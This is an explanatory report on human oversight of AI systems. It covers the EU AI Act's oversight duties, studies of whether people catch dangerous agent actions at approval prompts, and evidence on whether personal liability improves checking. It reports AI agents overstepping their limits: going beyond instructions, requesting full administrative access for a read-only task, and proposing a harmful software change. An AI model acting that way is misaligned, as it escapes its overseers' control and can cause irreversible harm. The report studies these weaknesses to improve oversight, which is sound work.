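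Human oversight under Article 14(2) aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. These risks do not include the bank's own losses. The overseer should look for refusals that discriminate against older applicants, for example. Banking law deals with loans that threaten the bank.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a limit on how many loans the agent may refuse before it pauses. The provider can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly review of a sample of refusals.

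Recital 73 in the Act's preamble adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override themselves (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 73*). A lending agent that can raise its own approval limit (point 8) fits badly with that aim, although recitals are not binding.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate":

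- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- to remain aware of automation bias
- to interpret its output correctly
- to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- to intervene or halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or similar procedure.

The Act requires providers only to make overseers aware of automation bias. A provider can do this with an on-screen warning and a training module, but an officer who understands the bias can still accept a persuasive summary.

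The power to reverse an output is useful after a refusal, because the officer can reopen the application, but much less useful after an instant payout.

A stop button can interrupt an agent partway through a transaction. If an employee halts the agent after it has signed a contract but before it has paid out the loan, the borrower is bound by the contract but has no money, perhaps on the day she must pay for a van. Someone has to decide beforehand which payments the bank will complete by hand. If the agent has passed work to other agents, the stop must reach them too.

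### Whom the deployer must assign

Article 26(2), set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention time. An officer with 72 seconds per file could reasonably argue that "support" includes enough time to read it, but the wording sets no minimum.

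*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that companies often assume that pointing to an organisational chart is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person understands the system or has ever overruled it.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the financial laws on internal governance that supervisors already enforce, but they must still assign overseers.

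A bank that uses an AI system to score individuals must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the assessment must describe how the bank will carry out human oversight.

### Supervision without approval of each decision

None of these provisions requires a person to approve each refusal. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides employees' pay rises. The overseer might check only that the results stay within a set level of parity, without examining individual decisions. A bank could monitor refusal rates by age and sex in the same way. This can reveal a pattern of discrimination, but not an isolated error, such as the agent misreading one applicant's payslip.

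In a guide that is not legally binding, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends more human oversight than the text of Article 14 requires. For high-risk uses, it usually favours having a person validate every action, even when there are many. It is wary of review after the event because the harm may be hard to reverse. In one of its examples, a public official must confirm each family's aid before the authority grants it.

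The provider's instructions can still make prior approval compulsory. Deployers must follow the instructions when using a high-risk system, so if the oversight measures in them include an officer's approval of every refusal, the bank has to arrange it. Two banks with similar agents could therefore have different duties because they bought from different providers. Requiring approval helps protect providers if something goes wrong, but a system that needs fewer staff is easier to sell.

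### Two people for a biometric match

The exception is Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply when a borrower takes a selfie to prove her identity.

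The preamble justifies the rule by citing the serious consequences of a wrong match. The number of comparisons is another reason to be careful. Suppose a stadium, where the law allows it, scans 50,000 visitors for people on a list of banned fans. If the system wrongly matches one innocent visitor in 10,000, it produces five false matches. If two banned fans turn up, most of the alerts are wrong even though the system is right about nearly everyone.

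One reviewer who rejects 60 per cent of false matches would let two of the five through. A second equally good reviewer would reduce that to 0.8 on average if their mistakes were independent, or to 1.4 if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5. Checking seven alerts twice takes only minutes, so the rule adds little work here.

However, the Act does little to make the two checks independent. According to the preamble, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their separate verifications. The Act does not expressly prohibit the second person from seeing the first person's answer. Both may also compare the same blurred image with the same database photograph, and a strong resemblance can then mislead them both.

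### Why police and border authorities may be exempt

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption depends on a law, so an authority cannot skip the second check just because it is inconvenient. The only reason given for the exemption in the preamble is the "specificities" of these areas.

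The Act's preamble lets the two reviewers work for different organisations, so the second could sit in a control room elsewhere and answer within seconds. This weakens the argument that a second check would take too long when a camera at a railway station matches a passer-by to a wanted person and officers may have only a minute or two. It would also help small border posts, which may have only one trained officer on duty at night.

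A better argument is that an officer who stops someone can gather new evidence. Asking for identity papers may establish who the person is more reliably than having a colleague look at the same two pictures. A short, mistaken stop also does far less harm than a mistaken arrest.

The Act also restricts how police use recorded images to search for a particular suspect. Article 26(10) generally requires them to get authorisation within 48 hours from a court or an authority whose decisions can be independently reviewed. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match. However, authorisation mainly settles whether police may run the search, so it does not confirm that the system identified the right person.

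These arguments are weaker for asylum. A wrong match could suggest that an applicant has lied about her identity, and she may have no papers to prove who she is. Officials also rarely need to decide within minutes. Yet a state may drop the requirement that two people confirm a match, even for a decision that could lead to deportation, while a football club must meet it before turning a fan away. A narrower exemption would let one officer act on a match to stop and question someone, but require a second person to confirm it before an arrest, a detention or an asylum decision.

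### When the duties apply, and what guidance exists

The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment of 8 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page, the oversight requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I.

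Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, which is valuable when the requirement is as general as "effectively overseen". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others were still in development, including prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight.

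The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, expects a final version by the end of 2026, according to its guide *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026). The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

AESIA's guide currently contains some of the most practical official advice. It proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether overseers notice. In its example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause real harm. But people who know they are being tested may pay more attention than they do in routine work, so the results will probably overstate how well they catch errors.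 A bank could plant faulty files in its live queue more safely than a hospital could, provided it blocks them before they take effect.

### The ability to oversee and the results of oversight

Articles 14 and 26(2) require that people be able to oversee a system, but not that they stop any particular share of its errors. A bank could buy an agent with a clear interface and a stop button, train its officers and give them authority to overrule the agent. The bank could then have a strong case that it complies, even if those officers caught almost none of the agent's errors.

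McClune (2026) complains in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody specifies how companies should meet the requirement or how anyone will enforce it. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, criticizes the Act more broadly for leaving critical regulatory tasks largely to providers without adequate oversight. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses the system's compliance itself, and no outside body has to inspect it first.

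The usual defence of not setting a numerical threshold is that no single number would suit every use. Catching nine in ten errors would be very good for a credit officer reviewing wrongful refusals, but unsafe for a doctor checking for dangerous insulin doses. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly argues that controls, including human oversight, should vary with how severe and uncertain the risks are. A company could also easily game a fixed threshold by testing its staff with obvious errors.

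This is a good reason not to set a common pass mark, but oversight can still be measured. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a checklist that includes error-detection rates, how often staff override the system and how quickly they react. According to DLA Piper, the checklist sets no universal target.

The AI Act already requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use. It could also require deployers to record how many planted errors their overseers catch and how many sound outputs they wrongly reject, and let the regulator set acceptable levels for each use. Under the present text, regulators could argue that oversight is not "effective" if it misses nearly every planted error. But that word appears in the provider's duty to design the system, so the argument would be harder to use against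 a bank that bought a well-designed agent and gave its officers too little time to oversee it.

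## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

The EU AI Act requires companies to put competent people in charge of high-risk systems, but it does not specify how many errors those people must stop. Much of the recent evidence on how many they do stop comes from programming. An agent that writes and runs code may ask its user for permission dozens of times a day, and each request is a small case of prior approval.

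### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the US company Anthropic, used to ask its user for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an AI model automatically checks proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

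*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor before the change. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

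The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the check alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6. By subtraction, both caught 137 and neither caught 110.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
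| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The total is 143 with the person alone, 937 (89.0 per cent) with the check alone, and 943 (89.6 per cent) with both, so adding the person to the check raises it by 6.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were apparently hard for both, although six cases are too few to say much about why. The correlation between their misses in the formula for two checkers is only about 0.09, so the testers added little mainly because they caught so few dangerous commands of any kind.

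Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which a person pays less attention as they answer more requests. A credit officer with 72 seconds for each approval would reach the fiftieth after an hour.

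However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 per cent figures come from different people. Unless the vendor placed the command at random, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

### Why a rejection rate is not a catch rate

Anthropic also reports that in real use, users approve 97 per cent of individual permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But they reject 39 per cent of whole plans the agent presents for approval.

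These numbers don't show that users caught 3 and 39 per cent of dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the user rejects 30. The user may have rejected all 10 dangerous requests along with 20 harmless ones, or rejected 30 harmless requests and approved every dangerous one. The rejection rate is 3 per cent in both cases, but the catch rate is 100 per cent in the first and zero in the second.

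A high rejection rate for plans is just as ambiguous, because a developer may reject a safe plan that would take too long or that prompted a better idea. Still, the 39 per cent suggests that the people who click through single commands are willing to object when they can judge what they are shown. A plan describes an aim in ordinary language and usually arrives before the work starts, whereas a command arrives in the middle of it.

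Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which requests were bad. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in law, where proving that a machine unduly swayed an overseer requires knowing what the right decision would have been. This is hard in areas such as hiring, where people disagree about what a fair outcome is. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias. Anthropic's experiment avoids the problem because the company knew that each swapped command was dangerous.

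The usage data contain better evidence of fatigue than the 97 per cent figure. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62 per cent of users have removed the approval step for at least some actions, either by using that mode or by clicking "don't ask again" for the tool that runs typed commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A company that took a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking could therefore be relying on consent the user never really gave.

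### How much weight the Anthropic study can bear

Anthropic sells the agent and had a commercial reason to want fewer approval prompts. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. It also commissioned the experiment and published the results in its own announcement of the product change they support.

The testers were also working on code that was not theirs. Developers have far more reason to stop and read a command that would delete a month of their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

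The choice of commands probably favoured the software, because they were clearly dangerous and an AI model can detect that kind of danger from the command itself. It is less reliable when the danger depends on what the user wanted. In a test described in Anthropic's earlier post, the check missed 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the risk but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

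Some of those 52 actions were in the test set because an Anthropic employee had refused them. So attentive people stop some of what their agents propose, though the set does not show how many similar actions they let through.

In the earlier test, the check blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary actions, so nobody can tell whether those who refused the dangerous command had spotted it or were refusing more actions in general.

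The company's other comparison uses real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may arise because people who prefer manual approval do riskier work. An AI model graded the harm.

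The independent developer Simon Willison pointed out that the check still lets 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, meaning those that customers depend on. The catch rate of 13.6 per cent does not necessarily contradict this advice, because an engineer examining one important change is doing a different job from a tester answering the sixtieth prompt of a session.

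### Experiments in which people caught more

People did considerably better in two smaller experiments that involved no vendor. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

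For another group in Yan's experiment, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. People still approved 46 per cent of those seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make them more discerning.

A third group of participants wrote their own rules in advance and mostly chose to have the assistant ask for their approval. When it asked about actions that went too far, they approved two-thirds of them.

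Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the group asked to approve every action, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35 per cent let it read private messages. Nobody had requested the call, but many people would welcome it. Yan counts both kinds of approval as failures to stop the assistant, so the results may understate how well people protect the things they care about.

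*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that were harder to judge. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a report. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the raw invoice data. With an ordinary approval prompt, volunteers approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. When the prompt spelled out the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24 per cent. Most of the improvement came from showing people the exact details of the request, the user's instructions and a record of what the agent had done.

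| Experiment | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests stopped | Sound actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, every action shown | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Yan, after screening by a model | 7 of 10 | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the effect | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

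In every row with both figures, people stopped a much larger share of the bad requests than of the sound ones, so they were not approving requests automatically. But they also saw bad requests constantly, and someone who finds a problem in every second request has good reason to keep looking. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to how often bad requests appeared. Still, if 40 of a bank's 1,000 large loans are bad, its loan officers work in conditions more like those of Anthropic's testers.

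### Frequent prompts with little information

When approval fails outside the laboratory, the damage can be permanent. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm. Among cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40 per cent of the damage was irreversible.

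The researchers identified user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, actions ran under automatic approval, so nobody considered the particular request. Some users accept automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt may show only a short command to run a file, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

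According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than other designs do. The equivalent at the bank would be a screen that asks an officer to confirm the refusal of application 4471.

These reports leave out the dangerous actions that people stopped in time, so they can't show how often people catch them. They also give little reason to rely on software alone. Zhong and colleagues found failures of automatic safeguards in 147 reports, more than they attributed to failures of user review. In 52 of those 147, a filter had judged a command by its wording and missed what it would do.

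### Knowing the risk is not the same as checking

The AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives some reason to doubt that awareness changes much. In the survey, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61 per cent, among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote.

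Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These habits are self-reported, and knowing about an incident probably does not cause carelessness. Still, a bank cannot assume that training its officers about the risks will lead them to open more files.

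### Biased advice on hiring and lending

Reviewers can fail in ways other than automation bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023 on decisions much closer to the bank's. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs.

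The applicants were real people who had already completed a task. Job applicants had done as many sums as they could in five minutes. Loan applicants had received 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and had decided how much to pay back. The professionals saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

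About a third of participants decided alone, and the rest saw recommendations from one of two AI models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this second group which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

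The discriminatory model still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic, discriminatory model discriminated against women. The professionals distrusted the advice in general but did not single out the bad advice. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

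Other research has found that people follow biased advice more readily. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, participants' choices mirrored the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Because the findings differ, a bank cannot assume that its officers will rely too much on the agent. If they already override too much sound advice, training that only warns them against trusting machines could make their decisions worse.

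Neither experiment closely resembles a credit officer's work. The Joint Research Centre's participants compared two short profiles and had no documents to check. Some of them later told interviewers that they lacked guidance on when to override an AI system and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. A credit officer who never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid lacks the same feedback.

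### Dangerous requests and wrong facts

People sometimes stop a serious attempt. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a 2026 incident in which the maintainer of a public software project refused a harmful change proposed by an AI agent. The institute judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Unlike Anthropic's testers, a maintainer knows the project, is responsible for it and can examine a proposed change as a whole. However, one refusal does not show how often maintainers stop harmful changes.

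For the bank's lending agent, the results on dangerous commands apply most directly to widening permissions (point 8). In an example from Anthropic's own offices, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the automated check stopped it. A person who saw the task and the role side by side could have caught the mismatch too. Some payouts (point 6) are similar, such as an instruction to send €200,000 when the contract says €20,000.

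Refusals and large approvals (points 3 and 4) are different because the request can look normal. If the agent has misread a payslip, its request to refuse the loan looks like any other refusal. The user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are closer to this situation. In one task, people used an agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study, participants who accepted wrong answers often defended them by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

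The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Each of these studies had only 12 participants, and none involved loans.

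## Does personal liability make people check what they sign?

The testers in Anthropic's study, who approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, had little to lose if they were wrong. A credit officer who could be fined or prosecuted for a careless approval might check more carefully. Many laws apply this idea by requiring a certification that makes the signer personally liable for false statements. Company executives, auditors and lawyers have signed on these terms for years, so there is some evidence on whether liability works.

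### Why a named person might look harder

Part of the theory is psychological. According to research reviewed in *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019), people feel accountable when they expect to have to justify a decision to someone else, which requires that others can trace the decision to them. Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* quotes the expectation that more accountable audit partners and their teams may do more work.

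The rest of the theory is deterrence. Someone who cares only about the penalty will do a check if

share of bad files × chance that the check finds the fault × chance of punishment for a missed fault × penalty > cost of the check

Suppose 4 per cent of the files that reach a bank's credit officer are bad, and a proper check takes half an hour, which the officer values at €30. The table gives the penalty needed to make the check worthwhile.

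| Situation | Chance that the check finds the fault | Chance of punishment for a missed fault | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents, weak enforcement | 75% | 1 in 50 | €50,000 |
| Original documents, strong enforcement | 75% | 1 in 5 | €5,000 |
| Agent's summary only, weak enforcement | 15% | 1 in 50 | €250,000 |

Most officers also want to do their job well, so the real figures would be lower. But the last row illustrates the general problem that a threat has little effect on someone who cannot find the fault.

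If the law punishes only carelessness, a check protects the officer even when it finds nothing, and a penalty of €37,500 is enough in both cases of weak enforcement. However, the officer has reason to do only what a court will accept as care. If 30 seconds of clicking through a checklist would satisfy the court, few people who fear only the penalty will spend half an hour checking.

### Company accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley

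The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302, as set out in the U.S. Code, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition.

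They also certify that they have designed internal controls that bring important information to them, and that they evaluated those controls within the 90 days before the report. They must have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by employees with a significant role in them.

Section 906 requires a further written statement with each report that contains financial statements (*Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, U.S. Code, 2015). An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the false certification is wilful, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

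These criminal penalties depend on what the officer knew, which gives a dishonest officer a reason not to find out. Other parts of the act reduce that incentive. An officer who certifies a report without reading it has falsely stated that they reviewed it. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a complaint in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, alleged that a chief executive had signed a certification without reading it or the filing. Section 304 also makes both officers repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares if misconduct leads the company to correct its accounts, and the text does not require the misconduct to be their own.

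The SEC has brought relatively few actions over certifications, according to Steinberg, a securities law scholar who accuses it of neglecting the requirement. The first chief executive to face criminal charges of false certification, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted of those and all other charges in 2005. A defence lawyer told The New York Sun, in *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, that the certification charge was "just another variation" on the basic charge of fraud. If prosecutors must prove that an executive knew the accounts were false, they can usually charge fraud anyway.

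In June 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of large companies to certify their accounts by 14 August, before section 302 took effect. Studies disagree about how share prices responded. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* finds no reaction among 688 companies, whether or not they certified. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) finds that certifying companies' shares rose more than expected and that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, a sign that investors felt less at risk from hidden information. *Stock market reaction to financial statement certification by bank holding company CEOs* (Hirtle) finds that shares in 42 banking groups rose by 0.3 to 0.6 per cent on the day the groups certified, mainly among those that did so before the deadline.

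Even the positive results are weak evidence of better checking. A chief executive who is confident in the accounts can sign early, and investors learn from that confidence even if the executive did no extra checking.

Studies of the accounts themselves give more direct evidence. Researchers often measure discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit not explained by cash flows or a statistical model of the company's normal business. Large discretionary accruals suggest that managers are adjusting the figures. Lobo et al. (2006) report in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* that companies had lower discretionary accruals after the act. Wilson, of the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, used a similar measure on more than 4,000 companies from 2000 to 2005 and found no improvement in earnings quality. Neither result isolates the effect of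 the signature, because the act also created a new audit regulator and required tests of internal controls.

### Audit partners who sign by name

Audit rules allow a better test, because several countries began requiring a partner's name on audit reports without changing much else. The accounting firm partner who leads an audit traditionally signed the report in the firm's name. The United Kingdom required these partners to sign in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

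*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before and after the signature requirement with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. In the first year, discretionary accruals fell, fewer companies just met an earnings threshold, and auditors issued more qualified reports, which record reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. In one comparison, discretionary accruals fell by 4.1 per cent of a company's assets more than in the control group, which is a large effect.

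A later study, *The facade of accountability* (2025), reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares British companies with those in four European markets that had adopted partner signatures earlier, and finds that discretionary accruals rose. "Real" earnings management, in which a company changes its business to improve its figures, for example by postponing research, also rose. The paper describes the signature as largely ceremonial, especially where the risk of a lawsuit is low and partners depend on a client's fees. Both studies use discretionary accruals and compare Britain with other European countries but disagree, so it is hard to put much weight on either alone.

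*Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) studied the Netherlands, which required individual audit partners to sign before Britain did, and used Britain as the comparison. The study detected no substantial change in audit quality, and its statistical tests suggest that it would have detected an effect large enough to matter economically.

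The United States adopted a milder rule. Since 31 January 2017, accounting firms have had to name the partner on a separate document, Form AP, on the audit regulator's website. Firms must file the form within 35 days of the date the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name. The regulator first considered requiring a personal signature in 2009, but accounting firms objected that it would increase partners' legal risk without improving audits.

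Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found better audits, higher fees and faster reports in the first year of the rule. Cunningham and colleagues also found some improvements when they compared each company only with its own previous year. But audits might have changed that year for other reasons, so they added control groups. One was made up of large companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting, and another of companies that had received their audit reports shortly before the rule took effect.

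Compared with these groups, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant change. The exception was how quickly companies recognised bad news in their earnings. Fees rose about 4 per cent compared with companies that had already named their partners, but not compared with the other group.

A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a real effect, so Cunningham and colleagues report how large the effect could be. For discretionary accruals, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.019 to 0.014. An improvement of 0.019, the largest in that range, would be less than half the British figure of 0.041. If naming partners improved American audits, it probably helped much less than the 2013 study found in Britain.

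The difference could lie in how the two countries disclose the name. The American regulator argued in 2009 that "the act of signing itself" would affect partners' behaviour, but naming the partner on a form filed weeks after the audit report removes that act. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers failed to replicate the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after others showed that its data from a car insurer were fabricated. The paper is therefore not evidence that signatures work, but because it was about where people sign, its retraction does not prove that they are useless.

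American partners also had much to fear before 2017, including lawsuits and sanctions from the regulator, so one more way to hold them to account may have added little. By the same reasoning, naming the officer behind each decision would help a bank more if nobody could previously tell who had made it.

### Foreclosure affidavits signed in bulk

In many US states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home. During the housing crisis, lenders usually proved the debt with an affidavit, in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the borrower's account. A false affidavit can be perjury, so in theory these employees faced a much harsher penalty than most people who approve things at work.

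In June 2010, Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, admitted under oath to a Maine homeowner's lawyer that he had signed foreclosure affidavits without checking whether they were true. He had been signing up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which left about a minute for each in a normal working week. Similar practices came to light at other large lenders, which suspended foreclosures while they reviewed their files. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over these practices and other abuses.

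The threat of perjury failed because signers were very unlikely to be punished. Most homeowners did not contest their cases, so nobody questioned the person who had signed. The employees also did not choose their workload. A lender that expects an employee to sign 10,000 documents a month has already decided that nobody will read them. Cigna had decided much the same about the claims its doctors refused in batches.

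### Lawyers and citations that AI invented

Liability should much more easily make lawyers check their work when they use AI. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes and delete the citation if the case does not exist. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, so mistakes are far more likely to be found than they were in foreclosure affidavits.

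Yet lawyers keep filing invented cases. Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

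Sanctions are usually modest. Of the 587 entries, 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, and 116 record a professional sanction. More than half record neither, and some are only warnings. Some sanctions are heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases and had committed other violations.

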